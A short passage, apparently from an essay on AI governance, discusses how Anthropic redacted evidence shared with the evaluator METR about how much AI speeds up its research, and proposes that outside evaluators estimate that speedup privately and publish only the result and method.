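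Companies have commercial reasons to keep such records private. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Access to the private version can even change the estimated speedup. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report.

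A company could instead let an outside evaluator estimate σ from its records and publish only the result and the method. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic show that such access is possible, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it.
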